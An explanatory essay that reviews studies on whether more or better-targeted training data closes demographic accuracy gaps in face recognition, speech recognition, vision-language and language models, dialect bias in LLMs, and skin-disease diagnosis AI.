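In two face recognition studies, training on equal numbers from each group did not produce the smallest accuracy gap, which suggests that unequal numbers are not the only cause. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer tested equal numbers of men and women in *How does gender balance in training data affect face recognition accuracy?* (2020). According to Hong and colleagues, the balanced training set reduced the accuracy gap, but an unbalanced one reduced it more. Gwilliam and colleagues (2021) varied the racial make-up of a training set of fixed size. Their balanced set gave the same overall accuracy as one of the unbalanced sets, but larger differences between groups.

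One possible cause is how the people in the photographs look. Another study led by Albiero found that models place photographs of different women closer together than photographs of different men, which makes women easier to confuse. Later work by the same group linked the sex gap to hairstyles, makeup and face shape. Bhatta and colleagues (2023) examined the role of hair in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*. When they chose test photographs so that hair covered men's and women's faces to a similar extent, most of the gap disappeared without any added training data, which shows that much of it had come from the test photographs.

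Exposure is another cause. A camera that underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin loses detail that a matcher needs, and NIST lists both as factors that raise false non-matches. A camera set at the wrong height for a very tall or very short person has a similar effect, because it photographs the face at an angle. More training photographs might teach a model to cope with dim pictures, but they can't restore detail the camera didn't record.

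Hong and colleagues warn against concluding from the gaps in balanced datasets that certain groups' faces are inherently harder to recognise, as some researchers have. Most of these datasets are collections of celebrity photographs from the web, and lighting, pose and image quality can differ between groups even when the number of images is the same. The racial labels are also rough. BUPT's labels, for instance, are based on nationality and the output of Face++ software.

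False match rates, however, differ between groups even in well-lit frontal portraits. NIST attributes this to developers not training their algorithms on diverse data and not training them to equalise false match rates across groups. The first reason supports the claim that better coverage closes gaps, but the second concerns the training objective, which adding photographs would not change. NIST tests finished algorithms without seeing their training data, so its results can't show how much each reason contributes.

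### How large are the gaps now?

The NIST leaderboard for one-to-many search, as described in December 2025, covers men and women born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia or South Asia. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. It searches with 858,098 photographs from visa-style applications against a gallery of 727,975 photographs from border crossings. For each algorithm, it sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who aren't in the gallery return a false match.

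At that threshold, one algorithm returned false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for East European women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. The 200-fold difference is partly because the gallery holds about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, so there are more people to confuse them with. NIST therefore also estimates the false match rate per comparison. That rate was about 4 times as high for West African women as for East European women with one algorithm, and about 60 times as high with another.

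Gaps between age groups add to those by sex and origin. For one algorithm in one-to-one matching, the false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. According to NIST, leading algorithms are very accurate, but their error rates generally differ between groups, much more for false matches than for missed matches. Some developers have reduced these differences since 2019.

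High accuracy hasn't eliminated demographic gaps in face recognition. In *Face Recognition*, a talk given in June, NIST scientist Grother (2026) said that a recent leading algorithm will find a person every time if the gallery photograph is recent enough and both pictures are good. Grother listed demographic differences among the exceptions and cited an algorithm that gave false matches in 1 of 16 searches for East Asian women.

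Grother also reported a gap that may have little to do with coverage. When a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI searched for people using photographs taken ten years after the ones on file, it missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys who had been young teenagers in the earlier photograph. Adults between 30 and 60 were the easiest to find. Teenagers' faces change quickly, so an old photograph contains less information about how they look now.

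British police have had a more practical problem with old software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the Cognitec program that police forces use to search the Police National Database. According to results quoted in Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, at a lower threshold setting the program returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people overall, with a rate of 9.9% for Black women.

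Cognitec had updated this version several times since releasing it in 2020, but the police were still using the 2020 release, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, the Home Office said it had tested and bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. The gap could be very small, or the test could have included too few people to detect a larger one. The Home Office's statement doesn't explain why the new algorithm does better, so it isn't evidence that adding data helped.

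False matches depend as much on the match threshold as on the software. A higher threshold reduces false matches in every group but returns fewer candidates, which makes it unpopular with investigators. NIST advises basing the threshold on the group with the most false matches. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that British forces successfully argued for overturning a measure that had addressed the bias, after complaining that it gave them fewer potential suspects.

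### Speech recognition

Speech software had a similar gap, and researchers have tested the remedy more directly. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, took recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans and ran them through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They measured the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

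where S is the number of words the system replaced with a wrong word, D the number it dropped, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words the person actually said. Averaged over the five systems, the rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. All five systems did worse on Black speakers.

The gap could have come from the acoustic model, which links sounds to words, or the language model, which estimates which words are likely to follow one another. Koenecke and colleagues compared identical phrases spoken by Black and white interviewees and found that the gap was just as large. It should have been smaller if the systems were struggling with the grammar or vocabulary of African American English, so they concluded that the acoustic models were at fault. They proposed training on more varied speech, including African American English. As with *Gender Shades*, the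 companies had kept their training data secret, so the researchers could only infer that it lacked such speech. The figures also describe systems that are now more than six years old.

Garg, Huo and colleagues tested the remedy at Google in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023). They had few suitable transcribed recordings of African American English, but a very large store of short, untranscribed voice queries. They trained a classifier to estimate whether a recording was in African American English, and combined its output with the speaker's approximate location. They then picked likely examples from the store for fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset.

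Fine-tuning a speech recognition model on selected queries cut the gap in word error rate between African American English and mainstream American English by 38.5%, without reducing accuracy for mainstream speakers. This is much stronger evidence that adding data helps than any company's update to its face software, because the fine-tuning data were the main thing that changed. Still, more than 60% of the gap remained. Better transcripts might have narrowed it further. Nobody had transcribed the queries, so the model learned from machine-made transcripts, which may have repeated some of the mistakes that the training was supposed to fix.

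Developers may not always need new recordings to narrow these gaps. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram and colleagues (2022) used data from a commercial voice assistant and oversampled groups of speakers who were scarce in the training data. This narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups without reducing overall accuracy. They also narrowed the gap by giving the model an extra input that indicated the speaker's group.

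## Do models trained on web-scale data still show gaps?

Google's engineers narrowed the gap in speech recognition by selecting recordings of the dialect their software recognized poorly. Developers of the largest image and language models mostly collect billions of pictures and pages from the web without targeting any subgroup, and rely instead on volume to include enough data from every group.

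Growth of this kind leaves the proportions roughly as they were. If a developer gathers ten times as many web pages of the same sort, each language keeps about the same percentage but has ten times as many examples. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, created a clean test of this at Google DeepMind. They collected 100 billion captioned images and drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion. The language shares they reported imply these counts:

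| Language | Share | In 1 billion | In 10 billion | In 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.353% | 354 million | 3.5 billion | 35 billion |
| Hindi | 0.267% | 2.7 million | 27 million | 267 million |
| Telugu | 0.036% | 360,000 | 3.6 million | 36 million |
| Maori | 0.001% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

Maori makes up one in 100,000 examples however large the dataset is, but a larger dataset should still help Maori more than English, whose error curve is already much flatter. The gap can therefore shrink even if each language's share of the data stays the same.

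### What did 100 billion examples change?

The models in this experiment learn to match pictures with captions. To name the object in a new photo, a model compares the photo with the text of each possible label and picks the closest. Every model processed 100 billion examples, counting repeats, so a model trained on the smallest dataset processed each picture about 100 times. The differences below therefore reflect the variety of the data, not the length of training.

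ImageNet and COCO are standard, mostly Western test collections. Dollar Street has photos of household items from homes at many income levels around the world, and GeoDE has photos of everyday objects from six regions. The figures are for the largest model.

| Error rate | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects, ImageNet | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Finding a photo's caption, COCO | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
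| Naming objects, Dollar Street | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Naming objects, GeoDE | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Guessing where a photo was taken, Dollar Street | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

Training on 100 billion examples instead of 10 billion made a significant difference on the culturally diverse tests but not on the standard ones. Low-resource languages, which have little text online, also gained more than other languages when the models matched captions to pictures.

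Most of the cultural gain, however, was in guessing where a photo was taken, which does little for someone who wants software to recognise their stove. The model improved at naming objects by 1.2 points on Dollar Street and 0.1 on GeoDE, compared with 0.7 on ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues conclude that scale reduces performance gaps. When training data increased from 1 billion to 100 billion examples, the gap between regions on GeoDE fell from 3.6 points to 2.7. But the far larger gap between income groups on Dollar Street barely changed, from 32.2 points to 32.1.

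Changing the mix of languages in the training data helped where adding more data had left a gap. Seven low-resource languages together made up 0.8% of the data, and the researchers oversampled each of them to 1%. Performance in those languages rose significantly, while performance in high-resource languages fell slightly. Since oversampling adds no new pictures, part of the language gap must have come from how little weight these languages had in training.

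### What do filters throw away?

Developers rarely train on everything they collect. Suppose a subgroup supplies 1% of 10 billion examples, or 100 million. A filter that keeps a tenth of the subgroup's examples and half of everyone else's would leave the subgroup with 10 million, about 0.2% of the filtered data. The developer would have to collect ten times as much raw data to get the subgroup back to 100 million.

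One common filter uses CLIP, an older image-and-text model, to score how well each caption fits its picture. Wang and colleagues compared 5 billion English examples that passed this filter with a random English sample of the same size. Models trained on the filtered data did better on Western tests and worse on culturally diverse ones. A second filter, which they had trained on multilingual web data, also lowered results on the culturally diverse tests. A likely reason is that a filter gives low scores to pictures and captions its training did not prepare it for.

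Another common filter keeps only English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) compared models trained on such data with models trained on images from the whole web, with captions machine-translated into English. Accuracy at naming landmarks was 43.8% with the English-only data and 49.5% with the global data. The English-only model mistook Iran's Milad Tower for Canada's CN Tower. But it did better on ImageNet, the standard benchmark, scoring 70.4% against 68.2% for the global model, so a developer who looked only at ImageNet would have kept the filter.

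The filter also reduced accuracy most for items from poorer households. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of items from homes with a monthly income of up to $200 and 62.4% from the richest homes. Training on global data cut that gap from 32.5 to 27.4 points. Dropping the filter narrowed the income gap more than a hundredfold increase in unfiltered data did in Wang and colleagues' study, though the comparison is rough because the models and datasets differ.

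Some of the narrowing between regions came from a drop in accuracy on photos from North America and Europe. Pouget and colleagues avoided most of this loss by training models on global data first and then briefly on English data. These models could match the English-only models on the standard tests and still do better on the diverse ones. Models that began with English-only data remained behind on the diverse tests even after fine-tuning on global data.

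### Can a gap widen as models improve?

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, tested 98 image models on Dollar Street and GeoDE. On Dollar Street, the accuracy gap between photos from Europe and photos from Africa was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest.

The tripling overstates how much the gap grew for a typical model. ResNets, an older family of networks, had an average gap of 14.5 points, and the best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023), accuracy rose for both African and European households as models improved, but almost twice as fast for European ones. On GeoDE, the regions improved at much more similar rates.

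These 98 models differ in design, size and training data, so the trend can't isolate the effect of data. The earlier version also examined dataset size separately and found that larger datasets did not narrow the gap, but the error bars were too wide to establish a trend in either direction.

A small amount of chosen data narrowed the gap much more. In the earlier version, the researchers retrained only the last layer of one model on photos from Dollar Street. The regional gap fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points on new Dollar Street photos and from 4.9 to 1.6 on GeoDE. But overall accuracy on Dollar Street also rose from 23% to 77%, which suggests that the model was largely learning the collection's own categories. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of seeing more regions.

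### How large are the gaps between languages now?

Language models still do worse in languages with little text online, though the size of the gap depends heavily on the model and the task. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a study for the language-services company RWS, tested 53 models in 30 languages. Each model translated English sentences into another language and back, and a panel of AI models judged how much of the original meaning remained.

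They compared the results with each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. The shares range from 41% for English to 0.0001% for Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of that share, so each tenfold rise in share went with a roughly similar gain in quality. The penalty for low-resource languages was large but had been shrinking with successive models.

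In a similar test in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Google's Gemini-3-Flash averaged 93.0 points in high-resource languages, 91.6 in medium-resource and 79.4 in low-resource. The next-best model in low-resource languages, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, averaged 64.4 there.

*HealMed* (2026) reports a similar divide on medical questions. Proprietary models answered an average of 79% to 84% of questions correctly in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while no open-source or medically specialised model exceeded 60%. The best non-proprietary model, Qwen3-32B-thinking, scored 21.7 points lower in those three languages than in six better-resourced ones, including English and Chinese.

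Strong models still score lower when only the language changes. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models the same evidence in English and in 16 other languages, and scored the overlap between their answers and the correct ones from 0 to 1. Scores averaged 0.077 lower in the other languages than in English. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop, at 0.101. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash had smaller drops but also lower English scores, another case where a smaller gap does not mean a better model.

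Some models still perform poorly in the languages with the least data. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that the base version of Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 98.86% in the best-resourced languages on a test of linguistic ability where guessing scores 50%. In the least-resourced languages, all the models tested scored between 60% and 69%. The later training that turns a base model into an assistant lowered scores everywhere, most of all in low-resource languages, so a developer can widen the gap even after training on web data.

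### Why don't more pages settle the language gap?

A language model works with tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list. Developers usually make the list before training, from the chunks that occur most often in a sample of text. A common English word is normally a single token, while a word in a language that is rare in the sample may take several.

Suppose a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language. A billion training tokens would then hold 50 million English sentences but fewer than 17 million in the other language, so equal numbers of tokens would not mean equal coverage. The same document would also use three times as much of the limit on how much text a model can handle at once, and cost three times as much if the developer charges by the token. Pouget and colleagues' image models kept only the first 64 tokens of a caption, which in this example would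 be about three sentences in English or one in the other language.

Adding pages in the scarce language gives the model more practice with the fragments, but it doesn't change how the text splits unless the developer also makes a new list of tokens. It is unclear how much of the present gap comes from tokenisation. Burkert and colleagues measured tokenisation efficiency separately from linguistic skill. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* lists tokenisation, training coverage, writing system and language family among the things that vary with a language's resources, and draws no causal conclusion from the differences.

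### Does more text remove prejudice?

A model can also process a person's words correctly and still rate the speaker lower because of their dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this by adapting the matched guise method from linguistics. They put 2,019 tweets in African American English and their Standard American English translations into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be". They then compared the probabilities that 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". A second set, in which the tweets in the two dialects differed in meaning, gave consistent results.

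No prompt mentioned race. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the pattern.

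Larger models processed African American English better than smaller ones and showed less open prejudice, meaning negative associations when a prompt named African Americans. But they showed stronger covert prejudice, meaning negative associations triggered by dialect alone. Training on human feedback made the open associations more favourable and had no clear effect on the covert ones.

Hofmann and colleagues varied the size of the models, not the amount of data. In the three model families with several sizes, every version had trained on the same text, so the results are only indirect evidence about coverage. The 100-billion-image experiment tested a related problem more directly, because it varied only the data. The image models matched a random picture to "male" rather than "female" about 85% of the time, and a hundredfold increase in data did not change that. Going from 10 billion to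 100 billion examples also did not weaken their associations between gender and jobs such as "nurse" and "doctor".

This is to be expected if the associations are in the data. Trouble understanding a dialect is largely estimation error, which more examples can reduce, as targeted recordings did for speech recognisers. But a stereotype is a pattern the model has learned correctly from what people wrote. Hofmann and colleagues note that the web includes mock versions of African American English written to ridicule its speakers. More text of the same kind would confirm the pattern, just as more records with missed diagnoses would confirm a risk estimate that is too low.

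### Have researchers retested later models?

Models trained on web-scale data still show prejudice against African American English. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All 19 were less likely to call a person hireable when the same introduction was in African American English, by 30.5 percentage points on average, and the difference was significant for 14 of them. The test used only 15 pairs of introductions, which Törnberg built by systematically applying known features of the dialect.

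When a name signalled race instead, the result reversed, and all 19 models rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 points on average. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found a similar change over time in résumé screening. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points, but none of the tested models released since July 2024 did so significantly, and several favoured Black names. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see. An audit that swaps only names would miss bias that appears with other signals of race.

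Other retests found smaller effects. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested how ten open-weight models would describe a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten associated African American English with more negative words in the roommate test, and nine did so in the neighbour test. But the average differences were modestly larger than those between people who like red and people who like blue. The models also linked African American English more strongly with both "dirty" and "clean", which is hard to read as a single stereotype.

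Models may show more dialect bias when they compare people directly. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate tweets on 12 traits, first separately and then in pairs. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised difference between dialects was 52% larger on average when the tweets appeared side by side, as applicants' writing might when an employer ranks them. Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, they found that explicit labels often increased the bias, but their labels named the dialect rather than the speaker's race. None of these retests covers the leading proprietary models of late 2026.

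Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce the prejudice by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of tweets. They gave the African American English version of each tweet the same scores that the model had given the Standard American English version. This changed the scores attached to the dialect as well as the amount of it in training. The differences in scores between the two dialects shrank for about half of the traits and grew for several others, including intelligence.

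## Does adding images of dark skin close the gap in skin-disease AI?

Software that diagnoses skin disease is trained on photographs, most of which show light skin. One widely used collection, from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), has 17,728 images. Over 70% of them show light skin and fewer than 8% show dark skin, according to Shabu, Ansari and Aslam (2026), in *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias*. This imbalance makes dermatology a natural place to test whether adding data from the scarce group closes a gap.

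The size of the gap is uncertain. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled six studies and found an AUROC of 0.89 for Fitzpatrick skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. But they sometimes inferred skin tone from the country where a study took place, and their list of studies contains at least one serious error. They list one study as having 1,850 images and an AUROC of 0.90, when it had 656 images and AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.67. They attribute the gap largely to unbalanced training data, but their analysis did not test that explanation.

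### The Diverse Dermatology Images study

The study with 656 images, *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), is also the best-known test of the remedy. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues searched ten years of records at Stanford's clinics for photographs of skin lesions that doctors later biopsied. The biopsies showed whether each lesion was cancer, so the labels did not depend on anyone's reading of a photograph. The collection, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), has 208 images of light skin (types I and II), 207 of dark skin (types V and VI) and 241 of the types in between.

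For each lesion on dark skin, the researchers looked for one with the same diagnosis on light skin. The two patients had to be the same sex and no more than ten years apart in age, and the photographs had to come from the same three-year period, because phone cameras improve. When there was no match, they chose a similar lesion that kept the ratio of cancers to harmless lesions the same. The light-skin images show 49 cancers and the dark-skin images 48.

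They then had three existing models classify the lesions as cancerous or harmless. DeepDerm and HAM 10000 were trained on images of mostly white patients, and ModelDerm was trained on images of white and Asian patients. The table shows AUROCs from the preprint.

| Model | Its original test data | DDI, light skin | DDI, dark skin | Light skin after fine-tuning | Dark skin after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
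| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

All three models did worse on dark skin, where DeepDerm did no better than guessing. The differences in sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, were larger. With cut-offs chosen on the original test data, ModelDerm detected 41% of cancers on light skin and 12% on dark skin, while DeepDerm's rates were 69% and 23%. HAM 10000 classified almost every lesion as harmless, regardless of skin type, because its cut-off did not suit the new images.

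Daneshjou and colleagues could fine-tune only DeepDerm and HAM 10000, since ModelDerm was available only through a website. They used 60% of the DDI images for training, 20% to choose the best version of each model, and the remaining 20% for testing. They repeated this with 20 random splits and averaged the results. The gap between light and dark skin disappeared in both models, and neither lost accuracy on light skin.

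Daneshjou and colleagues had also tried three training methods meant to reduce such gaps without new data. None of them helped DeepDerm, and the researchers took this as further evidence that the problem was a lack of diverse images. That evidence is weak, because they set up the methods to even out performance between image sources, not between skin tones.

The fine-tuning result is encouraging but rests on few patients. Each test set had about 41 images of dark skin, of which about ten showed cancer. Repeating the split reduces the effect of chance in any one split, but every repeat uses the same 48 cancers.

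The images used for fine-tuning also differed from the earlier training images in more than skin tone. The HAM 10000 model had been trained only on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a special magnifier, while the DDI images are ordinary close-up photographs, typically from a smartphone. The new images came from the same clinics as the test images and included diseases that were rare in the models' earlier training data. The preprint doesn't report results for a model fine-tuned on the light-skin images alone, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the dark-skin images.

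### Could the diseases explain the gap?

Matching kept the share of cancers equal in the two groups, but the kinds of cancer differed. Daneshjou and colleagues counted a disease as uncommon if fewer than 1 in 10,000 people develop it or, where they found no figures, if three specialists judged it uncommon. By this standard, 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin were common, compared with 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The uncommon cancers in the collection include Kaposi sarcoma and mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma of the skin.

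The three models had trained mostly on common cancers, so they might have missed many of the cancers on dark skin regardless of skin color. When the researchers left out uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's gap vanished, with an AUROC of 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark skin. The gaps for the other two models narrowed only slightly, from 0.11 to 0.09 for DeepDerm and from 0.15 to 0.13 for HAM 10000.

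This pattern fits both explanations. Disease mix seems to account for ModelDerm's gap in AUROC, but ModelDerm was also trained on more varied skin than the other two models, which may be why no gap remained on common diseases. ModelDerm detected four of the 16 common cancers on dark skin, but 16 cases are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

The same imbalance affects the fine-tuning experiment. About two-thirds of the cancers on dark skin in the new training data were uncommon types, so fine-tuning gave the models more examples of both dark skin and uncommon cancers, and either could have closed the gap.

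### The Stanford teledermatology cases

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues at Google and Stanford examined disease mix directly in a larger set of patients. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2025), they tested a Google model trained on 41,290 cases on 2,500 new ones from 22 clinics around San Francisco. The model takes up to six photographs and a short medical history, and ranks 419 possible conditions. The researchers counted it as correct if its top three included the diagnosis that a panel of three dermatologists preferred.

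The model's accuracy was 82.6% on cases from the same sources as its training data. At the new clinics, it was 73.6% for photographs taken by clinicians and 70.7% for those taken by patients. The researchers analysed many factors together, including age, sex, skin type, image quality and disease category. Several disease categories were associated with the model's errors, but age, sex and skin type were not.

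Skin infections were more common at the new clinics than in the training data, and inflammatory diseases such as acne and eczema were less common. When the researchers sampled the new cases to match the training data's disease mix, accuracy rose to 83.6% for clinicians' photographs and 79.1% for patients' photographs. Adjusting the original test cases to match the new clinics' mix had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 82.6% to 78.9%. The difference in disease mix therefore explains much of the shortfall, but perhaps not all of it.

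Rikhye and colleagues then compared several ways of adapting the model. They used a fifth of the new cases to adapt it and tested each version on the rest.

| Version of the model | Correct, clinicians' photographs | Correct, patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Recalibrated | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrained with randomly chosen new cases | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Retrained with new cases chosen mainly for rarer conditions | 83.7% | 80.2% |
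| The same, then recalibrated | 85.3% | 83.1% |

Recalibration adjusts the model's probabilities to match how common each disease is among a clinic's patients. If fungal infections are twice as common there as in the training data, the model should give them a higher probability. Recalibration adds no training images, yet on clinicians' photographs it helped more than retraining with random new cases did. The largest gains came from adding new cases of conditions that the original training data lacked.

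These results are good evidence for coverage, but of diseases instead of people. Retraining did not change how the model performed across demographic groups.

The study provides much less evidence about dark skin than its size suggests. Only 63 cases came from patients with skin types V or VI, and the skin type was unknown for another 536. With 63 cases and an accuracy near 73%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points in either direction, so the model could have been ten points less accurate on dark skin without the researchers detecting it.

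### Skin tone against disease mix

In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026), Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues compared four image models to measure the two causes separately. One was trained on images of skin cancers, two (DermLIP and MONET) on images of a broad range of skin diseases, and one (DINOv3) on general photographs. They left each model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its internal representations.

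They measured the effect of unfamiliar disease by comparing results on cancer collections with results on the Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN), a set of 6,517 images, mostly of rashes, infections and other non-cancerous conditions. They measured the effect of skin tone using the DDI images. They scored results by balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers in each class, averaged over the classes.

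| Model | Cancer collections | SCIN | Fall | Gap between best and worst skin-type groups on DDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on cancers | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Kunwor and colleagues conclude that disease mix matters more than skin tone. For the model trained on cancers, the fall from 0.62 to 0.21 is much larger than the gap of 0.14 between skin types. The skin-type gaps also had no consistent direction, with the cancer model doing worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 on the darkest.

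For DermLIP and DINOv3, though, the fall and the gap are about the same size, and for MONET the fall is less than twice the gap. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Guessing would score about 0.13 on the cancer collections, which had eight classes, and about 0.14 on SCIN, which had seven. It would score 0.50 on DDI, which had only two, so there is much less room for a gap there. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the cancer model's fall is about 0.49 and its skin-type gap is about 0.28. DermLIP's fall is about 0.20 and its gap is also about 0.28.

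The skin-type gaps are also very imprecise. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and the 95% interval for the cancer model's gap runs from 0.03 to 0.28. By a rough calculation, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.1 between the best and worst of three groups this small. The DDI images, which Kunwor and colleagues treat as matched for disease, are only loosely matched, because two-thirds of the cancers on dark skin were uncommon.

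Their evidence about disease is stronger. For each image, they took the ten images that the model represents as most similar and measured what share showed the same condition. For the cancer model, this share was 42 percentage points above chance on cancers but only 6 on SCIN. The model had never learned features that distinguish eczema from ringworm, so giving it the right list of answers would not be enough.

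DermLIP scored 23 points above chance on SCIN, and ten labelled examples of each category raised its balanced accuracy there to 0.41. The cancer model reached only 0.19 with the same number of examples. A clinic that mainly treats rashes and infections would probably gain more from starting with a broadly trained model than from adding dark-skin images to one trained only on cancer.

### What happens with equal numbers?

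In *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, Aggarwal (2021) trained two models to distinguish melanoma from basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer. One was trained on 150 images of light skin and the other on 150 images of darker skin (types IV and V). If a shortage of dark-skin images were the whole problem, the two models should do equally well.

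Aggarwal concluded that the model for darker skin did worse, and that developers would need more images of darker skin than of light skin to reach equal performance. The experiment provides almost no support for this. Neither model did much better than guessing, and their sensitivities for melanoma, 0.60 and 0.53, correspond to nine and eight correct answers out of 15, a difference of one image. The conclusion could still be true if lesions vary more or stand out less on darker skin.

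A later experiment found a gap in the other direction. In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) combined DDI with Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of images from online atlases. They trained four models on 165 images each to tell cancers from harmless lesions. The AUROCs are averages over 20 runs.

| Training images | Tested on types I–II | Tested on types III–IV | Tested on types V–VI |
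|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each group | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Types I–II only | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Types III–IV only | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Types V–VI only | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The model trained without images of dark skin did almost equally well on all three groups. Including dark skin in equal numbers raised the AUROC for dark skin from 0.88 to 0.93 but lowered it for light skin, creating a gap of 0.10. Training only on dark skin did not raise the AUROC for dark skin any further.

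The results therefore support one part of the claim, that images of dark skin help a model classify lesions on dark skin. They also show that the gap depends on something besides the number of images. The lesions in the dark-skin images may have been easier to classify, for example. But Shah and colleagues had only 216 suitable images of dark skin and tested on 50 images per group, so another collection might well give a different ranking.

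*DermFM*, a study of a large model pretrained on far more skin images, found lower sensitivity on skin types IV to VI. Giving those groups more weight, or resampling the data to represent each group equally, reduced the gap but did not remove it.

### Is the Fitzpatrick scale good enough?

All of these comparisons depend on the Fitzpatrick scale, which is a poor measure of skin colour. The scale classifies skin by how it responds to sunlight, so a person's type stays the same even if their skin darkens. As Shah and colleagues point out, the original version had no categories for dark skin, and the current one still divides light skin more finely than dark.

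Coarse categories can affect a model as well as an audit. When Shah and colleagues merged types I to IV into one training group of the same size, the AUROC on types I and II fell from 0.87 to 0.84. They did not have enough data to test the opposite change, dividing dark skin more finely. A developer who collects thousands of images labelled "V–VI" could have very few of the darkest skin without knowing it.

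Shah and colleagues suggest two alternatives. The Monk scale classifies skin by its visible tone, and the individual typology angle is calculated from measured colour. Neither measures how clearly a lesion stands out from the skin around it, which may affect a model's performance more than skin tone does. *DDI-COCO* (2024) adds a colour-contrast score to each DDI image so that researchers can study contrast separately from skin tone.

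### Can synthetic images fill the gap?

Real images of rare diseases on dark skin are hard to obtain, so some researchers generate synthetic ones. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures. They could specify the disease and the patient group, and they added the generated images to the real training images.

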